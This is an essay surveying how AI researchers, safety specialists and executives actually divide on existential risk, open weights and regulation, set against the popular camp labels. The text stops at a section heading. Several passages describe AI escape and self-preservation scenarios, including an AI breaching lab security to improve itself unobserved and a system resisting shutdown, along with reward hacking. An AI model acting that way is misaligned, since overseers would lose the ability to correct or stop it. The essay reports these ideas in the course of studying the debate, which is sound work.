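# What AI researchers and executives believe about risk, openness and regulation, compared with the camps they are sorted into

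## The camps people describe, and the groups whose views are measured

The people who build artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it is, whether anyone should be free to download the most capable models, and what governments should require of the companies that train them. Journalists, officials and the developers themselves often describe this disagreement as a contest between camps. As commonly described, a "doomer" expects AI to wipe out humanity and wants it stopped. An "accelerationist" wants it built faster, without government interference. An "ethicist" worries about biased algorithms and surveillance, and regards talk of extinction as a distraction. Each label implies a set of opinions, so knowing one of a person's opinions should be enough to guess the others.

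There is now a fair amount of evidence on whether developers actually hold these packages of views. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed thousands of people who work on AI. Company staff have signed open letters, and executives have given interviews, testified and made business decisions that outsiders can compare with their words.

Existential risk means the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power over the future. A cyberattack that blacked out a continent for a month would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because people would recover from it.

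P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. A programmer in the online rationalist community seems to have coined the term in 2009, and it spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) illustrates the range with two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy at 99 percent and Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Such figures are not fully comparable, because speakers choose their own event and time span. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what their developents intend, gave two estimates that could each be quoted as his P(doom): about 50 percent that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20 percent for extinction.

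A model has open weights when its developer publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run or modify it. Supporters say this enables research and widens access. The objection in *Beyond the Binary* (2026) is that a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it, and that users can get around its safeguards by training it further. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) note that the size of these models concentrates power in a handful of giant companies.

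### Where the labels come from

AI safety began as a research topic and later became a camp. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more capable than people as a threat to human existence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published after their early work, turned this concern into five technical problems. They include reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the task, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising work that people cannot fully check. A researcher could work on all five while thinking the existential risk negligible.

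Few people call themselves "Doomers." *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an MIT Technology Review article, draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Many in this group prefer to describe themselves as AI safety advocates. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became the Trump administration's AI czar, used "Doomer" to dismiss them.

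*Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for dropping the word because outsiders use it more than the people it describes do, and because it makes an identity out of a conclusion that new evidence might change. The writer had thought it meant someone with a P(doom) above about 80 percent, but heard several other definitions after polling a few people at a party. The post suggests "AI pessimist" instead. One commenter rejected the substitute and stated the package assumption openly, saying that "doomer" refers to a whole cluster of beliefs, of which pessimism is only one.

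Accelerationists named themselves in May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. Several readers replied to ask what it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer. The name plays on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which fear of AI catastrophe has influenced where money goes. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published that July, the founders start from thermodynamics. They describe life and intelligence as ways for matter to capture energy, and a market as a form of intelligence that finds new uses for it. They argue that regulators' models are far too simple for the system they want to steer, so heavy regulation suppresses experiment and slows adaptation. The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan added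 "e/acc" to their social media profiles, and Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023. Journalists also apply the broader word "accelerationist" to officials such as Sacks, whose complaints about overregulation don't depend on e/acc's theory.

The ethics or present-harms camp grew out of work on systems already in use. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, place Safiya Umoja Noble, Cathy O'Neil, Rumman Chowdhury and others here. Their subjects are policing tools that harm people of color most, hiring systems that mark down women's résumés, and low-paid contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for OpenAI. "Ethics" was a job description before it was the name of a camp. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company dismissed her, which Schneier and Sanders say was for pointing out the risks of ever-larger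 language models. The camp name is partly a convenience for observers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) says it uses "AI-Ethics community" and "AI-Safety community" for convenience, and adds that alignment research sometimes counts as a third camp and sometimes as part of either. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use their own acronym, TESCREAL, for a family of futurist ideologies that includes effective altruism. Torres treats e/acc as an extension of TESCREAL, and both see doomers and accelerationists as related.

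The newest position comes from two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect its effects to take decades, because organizations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast, and they think people can keep AI under control without drastic policy. Readers often call them skeptics. They reject that description in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, saying that their view could seem skeptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble. O'Donovan and colleagues have since applied the label "normal" to the researchers in their survey, who did not choose it themselves.

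Field remarks that the debate has begun to turn tribal, but writers divide it into different camps. Schneier and Sanders describe three: doomsayers, reformers and "warriors", who talk about AI in terms of national security and competition with China. They count Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, among the warriors. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) also describes three camps, but they are existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars, with no national-security camp. Individuals do not always fit one camp either. Hinton, whom Schneier and Sanders class as a doomsayer, told MIT Technology Review that Schmidt had "really recognized" how dangerous the technology could be.

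Such maps can show which views make up a camp's position, but not how many developers hold that whole set of views. Oldenburg and Papyshev read one text per camp: a problem statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded; Andreessen's manifesto; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), Gebru's organization. They chose these texts for being manifesto-like, and manifestos are written to present a coherent set of views. The two researchers present their work as a snapshot of narratives rather than a census.

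### What the stereotypes predict

Put in a form that a survey or a voting record could contradict, the stereotypes come to something like this:

| Camp | Existential risk | Open weights | Binding regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomers, or the safety camp | High, and the overriding concern | Against, since nobody can recall a dangerous model | For, up to licensing or an international halt |
| Accelerationists | Negligible or untestable | For, as a spur to competition | Against nearly all of it |
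| Ethics or present-harms camp | A distraction from harms already here | No clear prediction | For, aimed at bias, surveillance and labor |
| "Normal technology" | Speculative, and behind other risks | For, with some caution | For transparency and rules on use; against licensing |
| Executives | Whatever suits the company: played up or played down | Against, if the company sells access to closed models | For in public, weaker in private |

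The first column has the firmest support. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes the arguments of Yudkowsky and Andreessen step by step, and the two men disagree where the stereotype would lead one to expect. Yudkowsky argues that developers train AI on computers connected to the internet, and that a clever enough AI could exploit human and mechanical weaknesses in their security. He reasons that once it reached a less guarded cluster, it could improve itself unobserved until it was able to kill everyone. Andreessen answers that such arguments are untestable and that the claim is extraordinary. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment, meaning an AI that causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intent, as a risk that further research might show to be zero. They add that a system that took commands too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted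 it with important ones.

The safety camp and the ethics camp both favor regulation, though people describe them as warring factions. MIRI wants an international system able to halt AI development, a global "off switch". Critical scholars want rules against the harms AI causes today, and Oldenburg and Papyshev credit them with influencing the European Union's AI Act. A survey with only the question "should government regulate AI?" could not distinguish the two camps.

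The column on open weights has the weakest support. The e/acc notes do not discuss open weights, so the prediction for that camp is an inference from its faith in markets and variety. DAIR's dislike of concentrated power favors releasing models, but its principle that communities may refuse harmful technology favors holding some back. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose bans on open weights, qualify their position. They think open releases would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course.

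A camp label can be a poor predictor of policy views, because people with quite different beliefs about the danger of AI can favor similar policies. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues against trying to limit who can obtain powerful AI, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. She still takes catastrophic misuse seriously and wants that time used to build defenses. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published *AI as Normal Technology*, also published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in May 2026. That essay likewise favors society-wide resilience over nonproliferation, arguing that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint.

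Narayanan and Kapoor give the best theoretical reason to expect people's views on AI to come in packages. They write that a worldview's assumptions, vocabulary and reading of the evidence reinforce one another and form a "tight bundle", so someone who mixes two worldviews risks incoherence. But in the same guide they concede that a reader can consistently accept their economic argument and reject their argument about safety.

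Executives are stereotyped both as exaggerating the danger of AI and as hiding it. In the first version, they exaggerate because danger makes their product sound powerful and because costly rules keep start-ups out. In the second, they know the danger and hide it to escape those same rules. Schneier and Sanders give examples that could support either version, describing how Altman and Zuckerberg pressed for regulation that would protect the leading companies, and how large American firms pleaded with the EU to exempt general-purpose AI from its tightest requirements. Together, the two versions can explain anything an executive says, because a warning counts as hype and a reassurance as concealment. The stereotype can be tested only by looking at what a company lobbies for, what it spends money on and what it gives up.

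### Four populations under one name

"AI developers" runs together at least four groups of people, and most of the evidence concerns just one of them.

Paper authors are the easiest to reach because their names and addresses are public. O'Donovan and colleagues collected 165,226 names and addresses from articles posted in four AI-related categories of the online repository arXiv, then wrote to a random selection. This group includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Of those who answered, 77 percent worked in universities or research organizations. They can all fairly be called AI researchers, but most of them do not decide what a frontier model will be able to do or when it goes on sale.

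Staff of frontier AI companies do decide such things, or work closely with people who do. There is no public list of them, and a survey's "industry" category is a poor substitute. Field's industry group was open to engineers and researchers anywhere in machine learning, so someone who builds fraud detection for a bank would qualify, as would someone who trains models at OpenAI.

Safety specialists work in universities, charities and companies, and their choice of subject sets them apart. Most of those in Field's sample came through one fellowship program in Cambridge. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to apply to such a program, so the specialists' level of concern may reflect who enters the field more than what people learn there.

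A questionnaire would be of little use for studying executives, because they are so few and so guarded. Their beliefs have to be inferred from speeches, filings and decisions, all made with investors, regulators and rivals in mind.

These groups overlap. A safety researcher at Anthropic who publishes at a conference belongs to three of them. But a finding about one group does not carry over to another, partly because a small group barely affects the overall result. If frontier-company staff made up 2 percent of a sample of authors and all of them disagreed with everybody else, the headline figure would move by only two points, too little for readers to notice. The groups also differ in what they can see and what they risk by speaking candidly. Company staff may work with models that nobody outside has used, and an employee who signs a public letter may be risking a job, while a professor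 who answers an anonymous survey risks nothing. Even a perfect survey of authors would not show what OpenAI's staff think, and a chief executive's warning is not evidence that the company's engineers share it.

Researchers have drawn three main pictures from the evidence. In the first, experts form opposed groups, much as the labels suggest. In the second, most experts worry about present and near-term harms, and only a minority are preoccupied with extinction. In the third, most researchers are both hopeful and worried, which fits none of the camps. Some of the conflict comes from question wording, because estimating the probability of extinction is different from naming your greatest worry, and some comes from who replies. Timing also contributes. O'Donovan and colleagues closed their questionnaire in July 2024 and reported in March 2026, when the technology their respondents had in mind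 was well out of date. The pictures also differ on what developers want done about the pace of development, regulation and open weights, whether companies act as their leaders speak, and whether a person's view on one of these matters helps to predict their views on the rest.

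## The case that experts form opposed groups

If experts form opposed camps, those who agree on one question about AI should tend to agree on others, and the camps should still disagree after hearing each other's arguments. There is some evidence for both, though most of it comes from small samples.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and 111 answered. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from 42 earlier interviews in which researchers had responded to the standard arguments for existential risk, so he already knew people disagreed about these points.

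The answers fell into two patterns, though nobody had to pick a camp. People who agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to agree that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Other respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and tended to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent." These correlations could come from two distinct groups, or from a single scale running from relaxed to alarmed.

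The outlooks concern how machines will behave, but they are linked to preferences about what to build. Field asked when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on the statement that we can always turn AIs off, while those who wanted it never built averaged 1.8. People who use the camp labels assume this kind of link between beliefs about machines and views on policy.

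Safety researchers differed most from the other groups. On the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, they averaged 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But there were very few of them, apparently seven, since all nine averages that Field reports for the group are multiples of one-seventh. Most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship program that also funded the survey.

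Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from the safety literature, including instrumental convergence, the claim that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals because those help with almost anything. For example, a system built only to prove theorems would have a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it couldn't prove theorems while unplugged. Of the respondents, 21 percent knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had "heard of" it, which doesn't match his own breakdown.) Among those who knew the idea, 29 percent thought future AIs will be mere tools, compared with 41 percent of the others. The gap was wider for scalable oversight. Of the people familiar with that problem, 15 percent thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the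 rest.

Field suggests that skeptics may doubt the risk because they don't know the literature. But his data fit the opposite explanation just as well, since a researcher who finds it silly to imagine a program resisting shutdown has little reason to read papers about it. Safety researchers could also produce some of the correlation. They use these terms at work and worry about catastrophe, so including them would link knowledge to worry even if knowledge made no difference to anyone else. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was also weak, at −0.23, so differences in one account for about 5 percent of the differences in the other.

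In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read one of four short passages, including an argument about AI alignment by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, and a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern afterward, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field takes this as evidence that the two outlooks are robust worldviews. If only 87 people completed this part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, I would be wary of that reading, because a test that small could easily miss a real effect.

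Field reports that 78 percent of respondents, including most on both sides, thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43 percent thought people overstate those risks, at least a fifth of the sample must have held both opinions. Only 17 percent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and people in industry rejected that statement more firmly than the safety researchers did. The two sides in this survey disagree about how AI will behave, not about whether they want safety research.

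### Company researchers and academics

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The worry is that an AI system that does AI research could design a better successor, and so on, until progress no longer needed people. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because they thought it would make every other danger arrive sooner; one interviewee said it "just speeds up other threat models."

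Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a fairly clear path from today's coding assistants to systems that run whole research projects. Academics more often expected an obstacle that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because it is hard to train a model to have ideas that nobody can reliably recognize in advance.

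People at frontier companies can also talk about self-improving AI more comfortably than academics can. Every interviewee at a frontier company reported regular discussions of it at work, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. One PhD student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot."

Interviewees offered several explanations for the split: believers leave universities for the companies, people inside the companies have watched AI overcome one supposed barrier after another, and the need to impress investors rewards companies for exaggerating. These explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for whom to trust. Company researchers' confidence is evidence about AI if it comes from what they have seen, but much weaker evidence if companies simply hire people who already believe.

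People didn't always hold the view typical of their institution. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a scientist at a frontier company thought the change would be gradual and disliked the "all or nothing view of it." Sixteen of the 25 expressed some skepticism about explosive growth, though only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

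In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) separates the question of whether AI could improve itself past human ability from the question of whether that would be good, which the camp labels combine. He found that interviewees' answers to the two questions varied independently. Doomers and accelerationists, as people usually describe them, would agree that it could happen but disagree about whether to welcome it. Many academics in the interviews doubted that it could happen.

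How the researchers recruited their interviewees limits the conclusions that the figure of 20 out of 25 can support. They invited 182 people. Seven of those who accepted came from literature searches for phrases such as "intelligence explosion," and eight from conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. The other ten came through referrals and professional contacts, some of them made at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. People who have thought a lot about a danger are more likely to rank it highly. The comparison between workplaces also rests on only seven current company researchers and nine academics. The difference between the two groups may have narrowed since the interviews. Field wrote in August 2026 that AI had passed some of the milestones his interviewees named and that the topic was gaining ground in universities.

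### How far apart the estimates are

In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent because some people gave very high numbers. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, so even the people whom outsiders would call doomers disagreed widely. They were attending a summit on existential risk, and most had presumably already decided that the problem deserved their time.

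The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, produced much lower numbers. Its 169 participants were a mix of experts on various risks and superforecasters, people with a record of accurately predicting events a year or two away. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, the median forecast that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12 percent and 2.13 percent.

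The estimates of 25 percent and 0.38 percent are answers to different questions. The safety leaders could count any cause, as well as a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. The tournament counted only outcomes in which AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive. One safety leader put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, a view that would give a much higher estimate in the first exercise than in the second. The dates also matter, because the tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

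The comparison within the tournament is fairer because everybody forecast the same event, and the experts' figure for extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Part of this gap may come from who took part. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, according to a passage of the tournament report quoted in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The announcement also reports that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the gap between camps may be a general difference in how dangerous people think the world is.

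Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have now resolved, and they show that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. The experts had given 8.6 percent, which was also far too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, reports that superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that occurred on four AI measures, and experts 24.6 percent. Still, across all the questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with a person's views on long-term risk. These early results are a reason to doubt the skeptics' judgment of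 how fast AI improves, but they don't settle who is right about extinction.

The two groups gave very different probabilities, but their priorities were closer. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when participants divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

More recent work finds disagreement on a similar point. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered in rounds and saw one another's responses in between. Their median ratings of expected harm clustered around "substantial," but they differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes were. This only partly fits the idea of opposed groups, because people who disagree about the worst case may agree about much else.

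### Whether discussion closes the gap

If the two sides differed only because they had heard different arguments, a long discussion should bring them together. The tournament partly tested this, and paid participants for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially moved the other. The paper finds this hard to explain if participants were carefully weighing evidence, and easier to explain if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, on questions whose answers would come too late to embarrass them. One participant gave a more mundane explanation, that written comment threads were a poor place to work through such complicated disagreements.

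The institute then ran a more intensive project in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration in which 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics worked together to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of reading, forecasting, online discussion and video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant 31. At the start, the concerned group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25 percent and the skeptics' was 0.10 percent. At the end, the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Not all of this small change came from the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4.

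This result is hard to reconcile with the theory that skeptics are merely uninformed. The skeptics had spent weeks on the subject and could summarize the other side's arguments well, yet their estimate barely changed. Most of them were superforecasters rather than AI researchers, so Field's theory could still be true of some of the people he surveyed.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do the most to change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two sides expected a fairly similar near future but drew different conclusions from it.

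The concerned group and the skeptics were closer on the distant future. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a collapse in human well-being, the concerned group's median estimate was 40 percent and the skeptics' was 30 percent. They differed largely on speed. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

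Different habits of thought lay behind this disagreement. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. This contrast is good evidence for something like rival worldviews, but it gives little support to the stereotype of a skeptic who sees nothing to worry about. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

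The project can't show how common these worldviews are, because the organizers chose people who disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, and members of the wider effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants. These participants were all domain experts, while nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, so the gap is partly between professions. A random sample of 22 AI researchers might have divided quite differently.

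It is not unusual for an adversarial collaboration to end without either side changing its mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on 29 scholars who had completed 13 such projects in various subjects. About 34 percent said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said that nobody had, and 41 percent gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated." Experts' reluctance to change their minds about AI may come as much from how scholars argue in general as from anything specific to AI.

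### Whether safety and ethics researchers work apart

The safety and ethics camps differ less over the probability of disaster than over which problems deserve attention. Evidence for this division comes from co-authorship. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped who had written with whom. By their measure, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community, significantly more than in the randomized networks they used for comparison.

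The study also counted how many co-authorship links separate one researcher from another. Five or fewer links connected 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. Shuffling the safety and ethics labels at random, while keeping the network the same, raised the figure to 21.5 percent. So the two communities are modestly further apart than chance would put them.

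Roytburg and Miller attribute the distance partly to the ethics camp's familiar complaint about distraction, and partly to the other side's complaint that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to translate into changes to a model.

Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its data support. It describes contact between the communities as extremely fragile because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between communities. But the figure was 52.9 percent when the labels were shuffled, so a few prolific authors would lie on most of these paths whatever they worked on. When the researchers removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1 percent's share fell to zero in both the real network and the randomized ones.

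Their count of authors is even stronger evidence against two fully separate communities. Of the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection, 51 percent had work that matched keywords from both lists, 27 percent had published only on safety and 22 percent only on ethics. The method probably overstates how many people work on both subjects, since a single ethics term in a safety paper was enough to put its author in the mixed group. Even so, many researchers who publish regularly in this area use the vocabulary of both camps.

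Co-authorship is indirect evidence of what researchers believe. Scientists write papers with people who share their methods. Cardiologists seldom write with neurologists, and nobody takes this as a sign of hostility between them. Similarly, a researcher who studies how models exploit flaws in their training objectives may never publish with one who studies biased hiring software, but may be just as worried about that software.

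## The case that most researchers worry about present and near-term harms

When O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only about 3 percent of the answers concerned existential risk. The question did not prompt researchers to think about human extinction, as asking for its probability would. The team, which includes the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, concludes that researchers are much more "normal" than a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices would suggest.

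The team ran the survey in English from 20 June to 22 July 2024, among authors with papers on arXiv, and analyzed 4,260 responses from 92 countries. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 71 percent of the respondents had PhDs. The team reused some questions from surveys of the UK public because it wanted to compare the two groups and expected their opinions to differ markedly.

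### Similar worries, different hopes

Among researchers, 87 percent thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, compared with 57 percent of the UK public. Nine percent of researchers thought that the risks are greater, compared with 28 percent of the public.

The 87 percent combines two different opinions. According to Tech Brew, 54 percent of the researchers saw more benefits than risks, and 33 percent thought they were roughly equal. The same answers also show that 42 percent of AI researchers think the risks are at least as large as the benefits. Some of the gap with the public exists because about 15 percent of the public took no view, compared with 4 percent of the researchers. Among people who did take a view, the shares are 67 percent of the public and 91 percent of the researchers, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to about 24. The comparison is also between researchers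 from 92 countries and the public of a single country.

The researchers worried more about nearer-term harms. Given a list of possible harms, 77 percent chose misinformation and fake news, 65 percent the use of personal data without consent, 59 percent a rise in cybercrime and 47 percent a loss of social interaction. The team's first report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists disinformation, data use and cybercrime as concerns that researchers share with the public.

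On training data, researchers were if anything stricter than the public. Among researchers, 47 percent in universities and 43 percent in industry said that companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. In the UK public, 37 percent said so, though a quarter answered "don't know", compared with 5 percent of the researchers. Two thirds of the researchers also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts, which conflicts with the view that AI is a neutral tool and every harm is the user's fault.

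In all, 3,718 people answered the open question. Malicious use came first, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the impact on jobs (7.1). Existential risk was sixteenth, at 3.4 percent, behind hype (5.1), bias (4.5) and privacy (4.0). Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that the proportion citing existential risk was about the same in universities and industry.

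Respondents' main worries varied somewhat with what they expected AI to become. When asked whether AGI is inevitable, with no definition or date given, 51 percent agreed and 24 percent disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent to 1 percent) and less likely to name hype (2 percent to 10 percent). But the great majority of those who agreed wrote about something other than existential risk or alignment.

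O'Donovan and colleagues use "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, in which AI is an ordinary technology. The survey gives good support to a weaker claim, that researchers worry about many of the same things as other people. It gives less support to the claim that they see AI as ordinary, since about half of them consider AGI inevitable.

### What the 3 percent counts

Karanam did most of the work of sorting thousands of sentences by topic to produce the percentages. She writes that the team tried automated methods first but found that reading and labeling the answers by hand captured more of their variety. The team developed the labels, or codes, as it went along, and she acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped them. The final list has 50 codes, including one for people who said that nothing worried them and one for answers that did not address the question. An answer could have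 up to three codes. The percentages add up to about 137, so many answers had more than one.

The boundaries between some codes are unclear. The code for misuse covers "incorrect or inappropriate use", but its sample answer describes a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds more like malicious use. The code for malicious use covers harm by criminals and members of the public, but its sample answer also includes complaints about armed forces and profit-hungry corporations. Another reader could easily have put either answer under a different code, and moving a few dozen answers would change which worry ranked first.

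An unknown number of answers related to existential risk were counted under other codes. "Alignment and control", which covers worries about whether AI follows human values and stays under human control, was a separate code with 4.0 percent. Disempowerment (1.0 percent), "advanced AI" (2.0 percent), which covers superintelligent or sentient systems, and "safety" (1.6 percent) were also separate. The sample answer for "safety" is "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety," which many people would take for a typical statement of the safety camp.

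Adding these figures to the 3.4 percent could count some people twice. For example, an answer saying that AI might escape human control and wipe us out could carry both the existential-risk code and the alignment code. The published percentages show only that the two codes together cover between 4.0 percent of respondents, if everyone with the existential-risk code also had the alignment code, and 7.4 percent, if nobody had both.

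The table applies the same reasoning to several groupings, and for comparison to two groups of worries that have little to do with extinction.

| Codes counted together | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk alone | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Existential risk; alignment and control | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| The same two, plus disempowerment, advanced AI and safety | 4.0% | 12.0% |
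| Existential risk; alignment and control; power concentration | 4.0% | 11.3% |
| Power concentration; inequality; profit-driven development; tech companies | 4.3% | 13.0% |
| Malicious use; misuse; overuse; uncritical use | 10.6% | 26.8% |

One published figure helps narrow these ranges. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned at least one of the four kinds of use in the bottom row. The four shares add up to 26.8 percent, so overlap removed only about two points. At the same rate of overlap, existential risk and alignment together would come to just under 7 percent. Those two probably overlap more, because a person who writes about a rogue AI is likely to mention control as well.

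Including power concentration (3.9 percent) in the existential total is harder to justify. The sample answer for this code is about a few corporations controlling computing power, data and software, which fits better with inequality and the profit motive. Neither grouping is wrong, since a small group that used AI to seize permanent control of the world would meet the definition of an existential risk. But a total that includes power concentration may count people who were only worried that large technology companies have too much power.

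Counting every worry that resembles loss of control could double the 3 percent, or triple it under generous assumptions. The main finding would still hold, because a consistent recount would also merge the worries about how people use AI, and these would remain at least twice as common. No single subject dominates, and when asked for one worry, most researchers write about what people will do with AI.

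The evidence that these concerns are "near-term" is weaker. Karanam describes researchers' concerns as immediate, or as near- and medium-term, but the codes sort answers by subject, not by date. In one sample answer under jobs, a respondent predicts "massive unemployment" because AI may replace white-collar work entirely, which would take far more capable systems than those of 2024. Malicious use could mean a fake invoice tomorrow or an engineered pandemic in ten years. Karanam notes that few respondents who mentioned misuse gave specific examples, so it is often unclear how severe or distant the misuse they had in mind was.

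The open question also doesn't measure how many researchers worry about a risk at all. For example, 77 percent of researchers chose misinformation from a list, but only 8.8 percent named it when asked for their greatest worry. For the same reason, the 3 percent does not contradict the AI Impacts surveys, in which far more researchers gave extinction a probability worth taking seriously.

This also limits how well O'Donovan and colleagues' results support their advice that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that are already of clear concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". The number of people who name a danger is a poor guide to its size. For example, few doctors would have named a new coronavirus as their greatest worry in July 2019, a few months before COVID-19 emerged.

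### Asking for three concerns instead of one

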